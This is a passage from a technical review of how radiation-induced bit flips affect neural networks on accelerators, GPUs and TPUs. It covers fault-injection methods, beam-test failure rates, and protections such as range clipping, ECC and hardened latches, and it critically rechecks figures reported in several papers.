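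*The Weight of a Bit* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion from physical tests on embedded hardware. The tests used electromagnetic pulses, as in a deliberate attack, so the results are weak evidence about particle strikes. The pulses corrupted about the same share of bits in every format, but the floating-point models failed badly, while INT8 offered the best compromise. However, *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) points out that quantised networks also store scale factors, and that a flip in the exponent of a scale factor can distort every value that depends on it.

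The 2017 findings need a larger correction for block floating point, a newer format in which a block of numbers shares one exponent and each number keeps only its own sign and mantissa. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs support it. In *From Characterization to Microarchitecture*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) injected faults into an RTL model of an accelerator that uses the format. In the memories, exponent flips again caused most of the damage, and a flip in a shared exponent rescales the whole block.

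In the arithmetic units, however, flips in the top five bits of a 22-bit intermediate mantissa also hurt accuracy badly. To add numbers, the hardware gives them a shared exponent by shifting the mantissas of the smaller ones to the right, which leaves zeros at the front. After the sum, it counts the leading zeros to work out the final exponent. If a result starts with ten zeros and the first zero flips to 1, the count drops to zero and the exponent rises by ten, which makes the result about a thousand times too large. Protecting only the exponents, as the 2017 results might suggest, would miss these errors.

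### Layers

In AlexNet and CaffeNet, faults in the first two layers rarely changed the label. Both networks apply local response normalisation after these layers, which divides each activation by a quantity that grows with the squares of that activation and its neighbours. If a fault makes an activation enormous, the divisor also becomes enormous and scales the activation back down. The team flipped bits in the first layer and measured how far the activations strayed from the golden run. The distance fell sharply by the second layer in these two networks but stayed roughly level in NiN and ConvNet, which don't use this normalisation.

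Li and colleagues recommend using normalisation layers where possible, but that advice doesn't carry over to batch normalisation, which largely replaced the older method in image networks. Batch normalisation uses a mean and variance fixed during training. *An Architectural Error Metric for CNN-Oriented Approximate Multipliers* (2024) shows what this does to an error:

$$e_{out} = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \delta}}\; e_{in}$$

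Here σ² is the stored variance, γ is a learned scale, and δ is a small constant. None of them depends on the faulty value, so the output error is proportional to the input error.

Language models do compute their normalisation from the current input, but the evidence on whether they correct errors is mixed. Huang, Di and Li found that early and middle blocks of layers often corrected an error, which they attribute to activation functions and to the connections that carry values around each block. Ko and colleagues suspect that the same connections, together with normalisation, can preserve a corrupted value. They infer this from the models' loss of accuracy and did not test the mechanism separately.

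The retrospective lists greater exposure in later layers as a general finding, but the original results varied by network. In AlexNet, CaffeNet and ConvNet, the risk was highest in the final, fully connected layers, where every activation feeds every output of the next layer and little computation remains to mask an error. In NiN, which has no fully connected layers, the risk was roughly the same throughout. The language-model study found a modest drop in accuracy from faults in later layers. On a set of science questions, Phi's accuracy was between 81.26% and 82.21% with faults in any of the first 29 blocks, and just over 80% with faults in the last three.

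In AlexNet, ReLU and pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small area) masked about 84% of faults before they reached the last layer. Dual modular redundancy with a bit-by-bit comparison would therefore flag many errors that make no difference.

### Buffers and failure rates

Eyeriss uses 16-bit fixed-point numbers, so the buffer results are for that format. Each table cell shows the share of bit flips that changed the label, followed by the resulting FIT rate without ECC.

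| Buffer | ConvNet | AlexNet | CaffeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global buffer | 69.70% / 87.47 | 0.16% / 0.20 | 0.07% / 0.09 | 0.03% / 0.04 |
| Weight memories | 66.37% / 62.74 | 3.17% / 3.00 | 2.87% / 2.71 | 4.13% / 3.90 |
| Activation registers | 70.90% / 3.57 | 0.00% / 0.00 | 0.00% / 0.00 | 0.00% / 0.00 |
| Partial-sum registers | 27.98% / 2.82 | 0.06% / 0.006 | 0.17% / 0.02 | 0.00% / 0.00 |

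In the three larger networks, the weight memories contribute the most to the failure rate because the chip reuses each weight across a whole feature map, while a wrong partial sum affects only the next addition. For NiN, the weight memories contribute nearly 1,000 times as much as the datapath latches.

Some of these figures are much less reliable than others because they are based on very few SDCs. With 3,000 injections per buffer, NiN's 0.03% for the global buffer corresponds to one SDC, while its 4.13% for the weight memories corresponds to about 124.

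Li and colleagues say that Eyeriss's failure rate can exceed the ISO 26262 limit of 10 FIT by orders of magnitude. That claim depends on ConvNet, a five-layer classifier of tiny images, for which the buffers' failure rates add up to 157 FIT. The totals for the other three networks are between 2.8 and 3.9 FIT. ISO 26262 also sets the 10 FIT limit for a safety goal, not for a chip.

The absolute rates also depend on a projection. The real Eyeriss was a 65-nanometre chip with 168 processing engines. The team scaled it to 16 nanometres by assuming eight times as many engines and larger buffers, and extrapolated the raw upset rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit from measurements at 28 nanometres.

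The paper's listed memory sizes don't match its published FIT rate for AlexNet. It lists 1,344 engines with 3.52 kilobytes of weight memory each, or about 4.7 megabytes in total. At that size, AlexNet's 3.17% would give 24 FIT instead of the published 3, which fits a memory one-eighth as large. The table of sizes seems to count the eightfold growth twice, once in the number of engines and once in the memory of each. The percentages don't depend on this projection, so they are safer to reuse.

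The study left out transients in the logic between latches, and it left out control logic on the grounds that the host processor does most of the scheduling. Like other tools that only change numbers, the simulator provides little information about crashes and hangs. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) models the hardware more closely by flipping random pipeline flip-flops in an RTL simulation, though it uses small networks to keep running time manageable.

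### Catching values that are out of range

Li and colleagues' figures suggest that an error which changes the label has probably made an activation very large. In AlexNet with FP16, 80% of the faulty values that led to SDCs lay outside the layer's normal range, compared with 9.67% of those that led to harmless outcomes. Li and colleagues also conclude that an error which makes an activation very large will probably change the label, but their figures support this less well. Harmless outcomes are far more common than SDCs, whose share for this network and format is 0.32% in the retrospective, and this suggests that most out-of-range values do no harm.

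The team's first remedy is a range check, which flags all of them. Before deployment, engineers run the network on representative images, record the lowest and highest activation in each layer, and widen these bounds by 10%. After deployment, the host processor checks each layer's output while the accelerator works on the next layer.

The check caught 92.5% of the faults that caused SDCs, a measure known as recall. The paper also reports a precision of 90.2%, but its definition is unusual:

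$$\text{precision} = 1 - \frac{\text{benign faults flagged}}{\text{all faults injected}}$$

Precision normally means the share of alarms that are justified. Suppose that 30 of 3,000 injected faults cause an SDC. With the reported figures, the check would catch about 28 of them but also flag about 294 harmless faults, so only 9% of its alarms would be justified. The paper's measure also ignores false alarms in fault-free runs, which make up nearly all runs in a real car.

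The averages come from 180,000 injections in AlexNet, CaffeNet and NiN, using the floating-point formats and the wide fixed-point one. The team left out ConvNet and the two narrow formats because errors in them tend to stay within the normal range. The Eyeriss buffer results used one of those narrow formats, the 16-bit one, so the detector's performance with that format is unknown.

Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, reimplemented the check to measure its overhead. Their version caught 99.5% of SDCs but increased computation by 74%, and they reported a false-positive rate of over 30%. Each alarm also requires running the network again, which a car may not have time for.

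Their alternative, Ranger, replaces any value outside the bounds with the nearest bound and lets the network continue, without raising an alarm. The bounds are the extremes observed on about 20% of the training data. Ranger applies them after each activation function and after steps such as pooling, which can't correctly produce a value larger than their largest input. Suppose the correct value is 2, the bound before pooling is 10 and the next activation function has a bound of 1,000. If a fault during pooling turns the 2 into 1,026, clipping it immediately reduces it to 10, while waiting until the next activation function would reduce it only to 1,000.

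| Networks | SDC share without Ranger | With Ranger | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six image classifiers | 14.92% | 0.44% | 34-fold |
| Comma.ai steering network | 24.98% | 0.49% | 50-fold |
| NVIDIA Dave steering network | 20.42% | 7.35% | 2.8-fold |

For the steering networks, an SDC is a change in steering angle larger than a set threshold, and the SDC rates are averages over thresholds from 15 to 120 degrees. Dave gained least because its last step computes the angle with an arctangent, which can turn a small remaining error into a large change of direction. Ranger added about 0.5% to the number of arithmetic operations and did not reduce accuracy in any of the eight networks. Setting out-of-range values to zero worked much worse. In a small trial of that method, the classifier VGG16 misclassified three of five images.

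These gains probably come from test conditions that suit Ranger. The tests used fixed-point numbers, and the 16-bit version gave 14 bits to the integer part, so many flips produced the huge values that clipping removes. Each network also processed only ten images. Chen and colleagues excluded faults in the last layer because clipping doesn't help there, and they suggest duplicating that layer instead.

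*RangeGuard* applies the idea to memory. GPU memory typically stores 16 check bits with every 256 bits of data, enough for conventional ECC to correct one flipped bit or one small group of bits. Ko and colleagues instead use these check bits to protect short labels, each recording only the approximate size of one number. If a label no longer matches its number, the memory controller substitutes a typical value from the correct range. One version can replace two completely corrupted 32-bit numbers in a block with approximate values.

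### Hardening selected latches

The 2017 paper's second remedy protects the datapath latches, which become the weak point once ECC covers the buffers. Added circuitry can make a latch harder to upset, and the paper compares three such designs.

| Latch design | Area relative to a normal latch | Reduction in upset rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strike suppression | 1.15 times | 6.3-fold |
| Redundant node | 2 times | 37-fold |
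| Triplicated | 3.5 times | 1,000,000-fold |

Triplicating every latch would add 250% to the latch area. But only a few bit positions cause most SDCs, so a designer can use the most error-resistant latches for the high exponent or integer bits, smaller hardened latches for the next most sensitive bits, and ordinary latches for the rest. For AlexNet, the best mixture cut the latches' SDC rate 100-fold while adding about 20% to the latch area in FP16 and 25% in the 16-bit fixed-point format.

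These figures come from an analytical model that combines the measured sensitivity of each bit with published data on the three latch designs. They also depend on the sensitive positions staying the same. A chip hardened for FP16 would have some of its strongest latches in the wrong places when it ran INT8, and in the block floating-point results, high mantissa bits were sensitive too. *UniCASE* (2026) also protects selectively, using ECC only for the critical bits of weights stored in a 16-bit floating-point format. Hardening can also target whole blocks of a chip, including the control logic that Li and colleagues left out.

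## GPUs in a neutron beam

Beam tests can check whether injected faults resemble the ones that real particles cause. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues exposed two NVIDIA GPUs to neutron beams while the chips ran object detectors and an image classifier (*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, 2022). They then tried to reproduce the errors in software. Flipping single bits, the usual method, greatly underestimated how often an error changed what the network detected.

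### From neutrons to FIT

The team worked at ChipIR, part of the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in England, and at LANSCE, part of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Both produce neutrons with an energy range similar to that of atmospheric neutrons, but at a flux of about 3.5 million per square centimetre per second. The team assumed a sea-level flux of 13 per square centimetre per hour, slightly below the 14 that other sources give for New York. By the team's figure, one hour in the beam delivers as many neutrons as about 110,000 years at sea level.

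In the beam, the GPU runs the neural network repeatedly, and the researchers compare each output with the golden run. A watchdog program on the host computer stops and restarts the neural network if it doesn't respond within a set time. If the host itself stops responding, a network-controlled switch turns its power off and on. Each neural network spent at least 24 hours in the beam, not counting setup and recovery. The beam can also disturb parts other than the chip under test. NVIDIA measures FIT rates at ChipIR to decide how much ECC a design needs, and it lists failing peripheral components among the problems of putting a whole PC in the beam line.

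Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues kept the error rate below one per 1,000 runs so that, as in natural conditions, two particles would rarely disturb the same run. At that rate, only about one faulty run in 2,000 would contain a second, independent error. The beam tests of single GPU instructions in *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) used programs whose length was adjusted for the same reason. Those tests had wide error bars because they used only one GPU.

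To convert a beam result to FIT, researchers first divide the number of errors by the fluence, the total number of neutrons that crossed each square centimetre. The result is a cross-section, the size of an imaginary target that neutrons would hit exactly as often as errors occurred. Multiplying it by the natural flux gives errors per hour, and multiplying by a billion gives FIT. Take an invented test with 100 errors in 24 hours:

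$$\text{fluence} = 3.5\times10^{6} \times 86{,}400 \approx 3.02\times10^{11}\ \text{neutrons/cm}^2$$

$$\sigma = \frac{100}{3.02\times10^{11}} \approx 3.3\times10^{-10}\ \text{cm}^2$$

$$FIT = \sigma \times 13 \times 10^{9} \approx 4.3$$

Because neutron strikes are random, 100 errors give a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5 to 5.2 FIT. With ten errors, the interval would run from about half to nearly twice the estimate.

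*Demystifying GPU Reliability* (Fernandes dos Santos, Hari and colleagues, 2021) explains that a program's FIT rate doesn't depend on how long one run takes. A run that takes twice as long has twice as many errors but also receives twice as many neutrons. Using twice as many circuits at the same time does raise the rate, because neutrons can hit more active circuits.

### Detection networks and ECC

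The 2022 study used two NVIDIA GPUs, the 28-nanometre Tesla K40 from the Kepler generation and the 12-nanometre Tesla V100 from the later Volta generation. The K40 ran the object detectors YOLOv1 and Faster R-CNN and the classifier ResNet. The V100 ran a newer detector, YOLOv3, in FP16 and FP32. The team published only relative failure rates, not absolute FIT figures, to protect business-sensitive information.

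Crashes and hangs were more common than SDCs in every configuration. Faster R-CNN and ResNet had more than ten times YOLO's SDC rate and up to five times its DUE rate. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues attribute the extra DUEs to the many points where these networks synchronise the GPU with the host.

The table gives the share of SDCs that were critical, which included detections of objects that weren't there.

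| Network | GPU | ECC off | ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | K40 | 8% | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN | K40 | 5% | 25% |
| YOLOv3, FP16 | V100 | – | 21% |
| YOLOv3, FP32 | V100 | – | 27% |

There are no results for the V100 without ECC because its DRAM is too close to the processor to keep out of the beam. On the K40, the team narrowed the beam to two centimetres so that it hit only the processor.

The 61% is a share of silent errors, and it is high partly because ECC removed many harmless ones. On these GPUs, ECC protects the registers, caches and shared memory, where a detection network often tolerates single flips. The team concludes that ECC greatly reduced tolerable errors but not critical ones. ECC also raised the DUE rate by up to 30%, because it stops the program when it detects a double flip.

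The paper's percentages are hard to reconcile with this conclusion. It reports that ECC lowered the SDC rate by 21% for YOLOv1 and 13.6% for Faster R-CNN. If YOLOv1's total fell by 21% while the critical share rose from 8% to 61%, the rate of critical errors rose about sixfold, and ECC has no obvious way to cause that. The figures make more sense if the SDC rate fell *to* 21% of its earlier value. Every 100 SDCs without ECC would then correspond to 21 with it, and the number of critical errors would go from 8 to about 13. For Faster R-CNN, the same reading takes the number of critical errors from 5 to about 3. Critical errors would then be roughly as common with ECC as without it, as the paper concludes.

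To see where the critical errors come from, the team also irradiated the GPUs while they multiplied large matrices, which makes up 70% to 86% of the work in these networks. A single neutron usually corrupted more than one number in the result. Some errors ran along a row or column, and others filled a rectangular block.

A GPU computes a large matrix in tiles and assigns each tile to one processor block. If a fault sends a thread to the wrong block or breaks the synchronisation between threads, the whole tile can come out wrong. ECC cut the SDC rate of matrix multiplication about tenfold, but it mostly removed errors in single numbers and lines. Rectangular errors, which the team considers potentially the most dangerous for a neural network, made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

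In FP16, the V100's tensor cores, its dedicated matrix units, had a slightly lower SDC rate than ordinary instructions. In FP32 their SDC rate was about 20% higher, probably because Volta's tensor cores must first convert the numbers to FP16, which keeps more of the GPU busy. Their DUE rate was higher in both formats.

### Four fault models and the 8.66-fold gap

NVIDIA GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, which execute the same instruction together. One fault in the circuit that schedules a warp can therefore corrupt all 32 results. The usual version of NVBitFI, the tool that alters instruction results on a real GPU, changes only one thread, so the team extended it and compared four fault models:

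- **Single bit flip:** one bit changes in the result of one instruction.
- **Random value:** a random number replaces the whole result.
- **Whole-warp random value:** random numbers replace the results of an instruction in all 32 threads.
- **Whole-warp zero:** zeros replace those results.

The study injected 2,000 faults into YOLOv3 for each combination of fault model and number format. The table compares the reported shares of damaging faults with the share of SDCs in the beam tests that were critical.

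| Fault model | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single bit flip | 9.3% | 2.9% |
| Random value | 26.9% | 39.0% |
| Whole-warp random value | 45.7% | 50.1% |
| Whole-warp zero | 13.7% | 4.0% |
| All four combined | 27.6% | 25.7% |
| Neutron beam | 21% | 27% |

Zeros did little harm, much like flips from 1 to 0.

The team calculated the ratio of 8.66 by comparing the mixture of four fault models with single flips in FP32, although the abstract presents it as the ratio between the misdetection rate in the beam and the single-bit estimate. The beam result was close to that of the mixture. In FP16 the corresponding ratio was only 3.53. Both ratios cover only critical SDCs, while some rows of the table may include tolerable ones, so dividing the rows gives slightly different values. Comparing the beam directly with single flips gives a ratio of about nine in FP32 and just over two in FP16. Multiplying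 a single-bit result by 8.66 to correct it assumes that one detector in one number format is typical.

The comparison is further complicated because the team, to keep the number of injections manageable, injected faults only into video frames that had already produced critical errors in the beam. These frames were probably easier to disturb than average. In the beam tests reported in *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages* (Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues, 2026), images that the network classified with little confidence produced 7.79 times as many critical errors as randomly chosen ones, a factor almost as large as the 8.66.

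All four fault models used the same frames, so this selection doesn't explain the gap between them. The true gap may be even larger, since a single flip is most likely to change a decision on a fragile image. However, the selection weakens the claim that the mixture reproduces the beam result, because the beam result covers all the frames the GPU processed. On those frames, the mixture would probably have caused fewer critical errors than it did on the fragile ones.

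The match also depends on how the four models are weighted. The team injected the same number of faults with each, but nobody has measured how often a neutron corrupts a whole warp compared with a single value. With other weights, the FP32 mixture could give a figure between 2.9% and 50.1%. The denominators may differ too. The beam figure is a share of observed SDCs, because nobody can count the strikes that had no effect. The paper calls its injection figures vulnerability factors, which are normally shares of all injected faults. The study is good evidence that single flips miss important errors, but weaker evidence that this mixture is right.

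### How faults spread through a warp

The idea of corrupting a whole warp came from earlier work that Fernandes dos Santos, Rodriguez Condia and colleagues (2021) describe in *Revealing GPUs Vulnerabilities by Combining Register-Transfer and Software-Level Fault Injection*. The researchers used FlexGripPlus, an open-source RTL model of NVIDIA's much older G80 architecture. They injected more than 1.5 million faults into its scheduler, pipeline registers and arithmetic units while it ran 12 common instructions and a small matrix multiplication. They left out the memories, assuming that ECC protects them.

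When a fault in the scheduler corrupted results, it affected an average of 28 of the 32 threads in a warp. Faults in the pipeline registers affected an average of 18. About 16% of those registers hold control signals, but faults in them caused most of the pipeline's crashes and the errors that spread across threads. A fault in an ordinary arithmetic unit affected one thread, because each thread has its own unit.

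*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a gate-level study of a production GPU, found that a corrupted result typically had about 24 wrong bits, scattered at random, and that single-bit flips were a minority.

The team recorded how far each wrong result was from the correct one, then used NVBitFI to inject errors of the same relative size into eight programs on a Volta GPU. The table compares how often these errors changed a program's output with how often single-bit flips did.

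| Program | Single bit flip | Errors from the RTL model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotspot (physics) | 25% | 37% | 48% |
| Lava (particle simulation) | 69% | 91% | 32% |
| LeNet (image classifier) | 3% | 4% | 33% |
| YOLOv3 (object detector) | 17% | 27% | 59% |

The often-quoted 48% underestimate comes from Hotspot, a physics program for which the RTL-based estimate was 48% higher than the single-bit estimate. Single-bit flips therefore missed about a third of the errors. For YOLOv3, the paper's text gives 50%, which exceeds its stated maximum of 48%, and the rounded values in its table give 59%. The paper's average of 18% matches the average for the six programs that aren't neural networks. Including LeNet and YOLOv3 raises it to about 25%.

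These figures are much smaller than 8.66 because they count any change in the output and because the injected errors affected only one thread at a time, to allow a fair comparison with single flips. Neither single flips nor single-thread errors changed any of LeNet's classifications. When the team instead corrupted an entire tile of a matrix multiplication, 20% of the resulting errors changed LeNet's classification and 15% caused serious detection errors in YOLOv3.

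The combined method took 350 GPU hours to run 48,000 injections, which would have taken about 54 years entirely in RTL simulation. However, its error patterns come from an old design without tensor cores.

Single bit flips are still somewhat useful for predicting failure rates. In *Demystifying GPU Reliability*, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues measured the FIT rates of individual GPU units in the beam, then injected single flips to estimate how often a fault in each unit would corrupt a program. They also adjusted for how many units each program kept busy. For most programs, the predicted SDC rate was within a factor of five of the rate measured in the beam. The predicted rates of crashes and hangs were too low by orders of magnitude, because most of these failures start in circuits that the injection tools can't reach.

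### Newer GPUs and vision transformers

Ahmadilivani and colleagues tested newer GPUs and networks than those in the K40 and V100 experiments. At ChipIR, they ran two vision transformers, ViT and Swin, on three RTX A2000 workstation GPUs from the Ampere generation, with ECC on. These networks divide an image into patches and calculate how strongly the patches relate to one another.

Testing each image in the standard ImageNet validation set for an hour would take 5.7 years of beam time, so the team used sets of 32 images. They chose the images either at random or by confidence, measured as the difference between the network's two highest probabilities. Their published cross-sections convert directly to FIT.

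| Network | Images | Critical SDC cross-section (cm²) | FIT at sea level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | random | 5.25 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.7 |
| ViT | high confidence | 1.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.0 |
| Swin | random | 1.45 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.9 |
| Swin | high confidence | 1.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.4 |
| Average of both | low confidence | 8.23 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10.7 |

The same hardware can thus appear to have a critical failure rate of 1 FIT or 11 FIT, depending on the images used in the test. A much smaller error is enough to change the predicted class for an ambulance that ViT barely distinguishes from a fire engine than for a clear picture of a dog.

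Some of these rates are based on very few errors. At the average fluence of 3.33 × 10¹⁰ neutrons per square centimetre, the low-confidence rate corresponds to about 27 critical errors per test, but ViT's rate for random images corresponds to only about two. The paper's largest ratio, 22 between low-confidence images and one of the random sets, may depend on a single error. Small error counts may also explain why high-confidence images unexpectedly failed more often than random ones.

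The software results support the main pattern with far more data. The team injected faults while the networks processed every correctly classified image in the validation set. On the low-confidence sets, 51.3% of faults changed the classification, compared with 1.49% on the high-confidence sets. A driving system could therefore show a much lower failure rate when tested on clear daylight pictures than on a set that includes distant pedestrians at dusk.

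*Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* covers 12 vision transformers on two NVIDIA GPU architectures, with more than 70 hours of beam tests. It also proposes MaxiMals, a correction method that limits corrupted values using experimentally tuned bounds. MaxiMals corrected 90.7% of critical failures and added as little as 5.61% to the running time.

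### Google's edge chip

The Coral Edge TPU is a small Google accelerator that uses at most two watts. It computes with 8-bit integers on a systolic array, a grid of MAC units that pass data to their neighbours. Its input buffers have no error protection. In *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025) tested six vision transformers on it for more than 266 hours at ChipIR. At the paper's conversion rate of 1,844 years per minute, this equals about 29 million years of natural exposure. The paper reports 258 billion years, but that figure should be in hours.

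On the Coral, SDCs were much more common than crashes, the reverse of the GPU results. The Coral's driver software runs on a separate Raspberry Pi, which the researchers kept out of the beam. The difference therefore reflects which hardware was in the beam as well as how the chips work.

ViT-16, which has 16 attention heads, had 5.31 times the SDC rate of ViT-8, which has eight. An attention head is the part of a transformer that compares image patches. ViT-16's heads are also twice as large, so the team tested single heads of both sizes and found similar failure rates. They conclude that the number of heads matters more than their size. ViT-16 was also more accurate than ViT-8, at 97% against 93%.

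Few of the errors changed a classification. Coelho and colleagues identified the ones that did by irradiating individual parts of the network, saving the corrupted outputs and feeding them into the complete network. Errors were most frequent in the transformer layers, which do most of the computing, but these rarely affected the result. The first step, patch embedding, turns image patches into numbers for the later layers. Errors there changed the classification in about 15% of cases for ViT-8 and 20% for ViT-16. Running this step twice would add little computing.

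A transformer whose first step uses overlapping convolutions had the lowest SDC rate of the six, and ViT-8's rate was 1.71 times as high. The overlap lets neighbouring patches share some information, which may help the network recover when one patch is corrupted.

### Proton tests of car modules and a data-centre TPU

Satellite builders are interested in the same compact computers as carmakers, and several tests of these modules have used protons, which are common in orbit. *Sources of Single Event Effects in the NVIDIA Xavier SoC Family* (2022) compares the commercial Xavier NX with the Xavier Industrial, which targets cars, and tries to trace errors to parts of the CPU and GPU. For the newer Jetson AGX Orin, *Single Event Effects and Total Ionizing Dose Radiation Testing of NVIDIA Jetson* reports an initial operating limit of 19 krad of absorbed radiation. This limit concerns damage that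 builds up over time, so it can't be converted into a soft error rate.

Google has published error rates for a much larger chip, its Trillium TPU data-centre accelerator. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) put one in a 67 MeV proton beam at the University of California, Davis, and ran a transformer and several stress tests on it. Their paper, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, studies whether satellites could carry data centres.

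| Event | Average dose per event | Cross-section per chip (cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption | 14.4 to 20 rad | 6 to 9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Uncorrectable error in the attached memory | 44 rad | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| System crash | 5,000 rad | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The satellites would receive an estimated 150 rad a year behind substantial shielding. At one silent data corruption (SDC) per 17 rad, each chip would have about nine a year. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that this is roughly one failure per three million inferences, at one inference per second. They consider the rate probably acceptable for running a trained model. They leave open how it would affect training, where a corrupted number can carry over into later steps.

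The SDC rate at ground level would be far lower. If atmospheric neutrons corrupted the chip about as easily as these protons did, the measured cross-sections would give roughly 80 to 120 FIT at sea level. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the protons had lost varying amounts of energy before they reached the chip. It also can't be compared directly with the RTX A2000 figures, which include only errors that changed a classification.

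As in the GPU tests, memory protection did not remove the main source of silent errors. Some wrong results appeared without a memory error report, and the team concluded that most soft errors came from the TPU's logic and on-chip SRAM. They couldn't tell how many errors ECC had corrected in the attached memory, because its firmware reports single-bit corrections only above the manufacturer's threshold. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), a later survey, still describes the reliability of commercial chips in orbit as uncertain and recommends combining ECC with duplicated computations and checks on the final output.

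## Systolic arrays and tensor cores: fast against detailed injection

Changing a number in PyTorch barely slows a network down, while simulating the same run register by register can take thousands of times as long. The fast method is useful only if it gives similar results to the slow one, and studies that compare them disagree on whether it underestimates or overestimates the effects of faults. On NVIDIA's open-source accelerator, simple software injection underestimated the failure rate by a factor of up to 25. On a systolic array it overestimated the share of critical faults about fivefold, and on a GPU's tensor cores it also overestimated the damage. The studies differ in which circuits they include, especially the control logic, and in what they treat as the correct answer.

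### From one flip-flop to the outputs it can reach

*FIdelity* (He, Balaprakash and Li, 2020) predicts the effect of a bit flip without simulating the circuit. It uses the accelerator's dataflow, the fixed schedule for moving weights and activations through the MAC units. The schedule is fixed, so the value in a given register in a given cycle always feeds the same set of outputs. A register's reuse factor is the largest number of outputs that one flip in it can corrupt.

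One configuration of NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator, has 16 MAC units. Each cycle, the chip sends one activation to all 16 units. Each unit multiplies it by a different weight and works on a different channel, one of the grids of numbers that make up a layer's output. A unit keeps its weight for 16 cycles while the activations change, then loads the next one. Suppose each channel has 56 × 56 outputs, or 3,136.

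- A flip in the register that holds the activation corrupts 16 outputs, one at the same position in each of 16 channels.
- A flip in a weight register corrupts between 1 and 16 neighbouring outputs in one channel. If the bit flips in the twelfth of the 16 cycles, the wrong weight affects the five outputs of cycles 12 to 16.
- A flip in a partial sum corrupts one output.
- A weight that flips on its way into the on-chip buffer stays wrong while the buffer holds it, and corrupts all 3,136 outputs in its channel.

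A tool that flips a weight in PyTorch always corrupts all 3,136 outputs, at least 196 times as many as a flip in the weight register of a MAC unit would corrupt.

FIdelity works out which outputs a fault can reach, recomputes them in TensorFlow with the flipped bit, and lets the rest of the network run normally. It needs the schedule and a block diagram but no RTL, so engineers can use it before the detailed design exists. In tests by He et al., it ran more than 10,000 times as fast as RTL simulation. The table shows what share of NVDLA's flip-flops falls into each category.

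| Flip-flops | Share | Outputs that one flip can corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Activations and weights, before the buffer | 7.3% | all that use the value |
| Activations, after the buffer | 16.2% | 16 |
| Weights, after the buffer | 21.6% | 1 to 16 |
| Partial sums and outputs | 37.9% | 1 |
| Local control | 5.7% | 1 |
| Global control | 11.3% | many or all |

Control flip-flops, which don't correspond to any number in the network, are either local or global. Local ones act on particular datapath registers, for example by marking a product as valid. FIdelity models a fault in one of these by putting a random number in the affected output. Global ones hold settings such as the layer's size, and the counters that generate memory addresses. A fault in one of these can corrupt most of a layer, so FIdelity counts every fault in an active global control flip-flop as a failure.

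He et al. checked accuracy against an RTL simulation of NVDLA. They injected 60,000 faults into the simulation, 10,000 for each of six layers from image, language and other networks, and 10,028 of the faults had an effect.

- **Datapath (8,262 faults):** FIdelity predicted the same wrong outputs, with exactly the same wrong values.
- **Local control (138 faults):** it identified the right output but not the right value, since it fills in a random one.
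- **Global control (the remaining 1,628):** the assumption of certain failure was slightly too pessimistic. In further simulations, about 9.5% of global control faults left the network's final answer acceptable.

This strongly supports the datapath models, but it doesn't validate the failure rate FIdelity calculates from them. The comparison covered only faults that changed something, leaving out nearly 50,000 that were masked in the RTL simulation. FIdelity estimates much of that masking separately, from how long each part of the chip sits idle. He and colleagues calculate that checking the failure rate directly would take more than 100 million processor hours.

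They then ran 46 million injections with FIdelity. For the object detector YOLO, they estimated that unprotected flip-flops would contribute 9.5 FIT, using a raw rate of 600 FIT per megabyte and counting a change of more than 10% in the precision score as a failure. They compared this with a limit of 0.2 FIT, the flip-flops' share, by area, of a 10 FIT allowance for the whole chipset. Global control contributed the most to the failure rates, but three image classifiers would still have exceeded 0.2 FIT if global control had caused no failures.

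When He and colleagues instead injected single bit flips into the network's numbers, they estimated a failure rate up to 25 times lower. Much of that gap must come from faults in global control, which this simpler method leaves out.

The absolute rate is less certain than the comparison. *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators* (He, 2023), a doctoral dissertation, counts NVDLA's flip-flops again and lowers the global control share from 11.3% to 7.3%, yet gives the same 9.5 FIT for YOLO. The dissertation also extends the method to several flips at once. If the flips act independently, their effects add up, so a flip that corrupts 16 outputs and another that corrupts one different output give 17 wrong outputs. If they interact within a layer, using the method requires knowing how the pipeline stages connect.

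### Simulating only the part that holds the fault

Cross-layer simulation keeps the real circuit description but runs it only where the fault is. Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *ENFOR-SA*, apply it to Gemmini, an open-source accelerator built around a systolic array. Each injection has four steps:

1. PyTorch runs the network as far as the chosen layer.
2. The tool cuts out one small block of activations and one of weights, and passes them to an RTL model of the array.
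3. The model multiplies the blocks cycle by cycle, with one bit flipped in one register.
4. The result goes back into the layer's output, and PyTorch runs the remaining layers.

In the third step, ENFOR-SA flips a bit without changing the circuit description. It uses the order in which Verilator, the program that turns the description into fast C++ code, updates a chain of registers. Verilator starts at the end, so register 3 copies register 2 before register 2 copies register 1. If ENFOR-SA flips a bit in register 2 just before this update, register 3 receives the wrong value and register 2 immediately receives a correct one, leaving the flip in register 3 alone. HDFIT, an older tool, adds injection code to every assignment in the description, and an 8 × 8 array has 632 of them. ENFOR-SA simulated a test layer about twice as fast as HDFIT on average.

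ENFOR-SA took 6% longer on average than software-only injection across ten image classifiers that compute with 8-bit integers, with a range of 1.3% to 14.7%. The slowdown is small because each injection simulates only one block of one layer in RTL.

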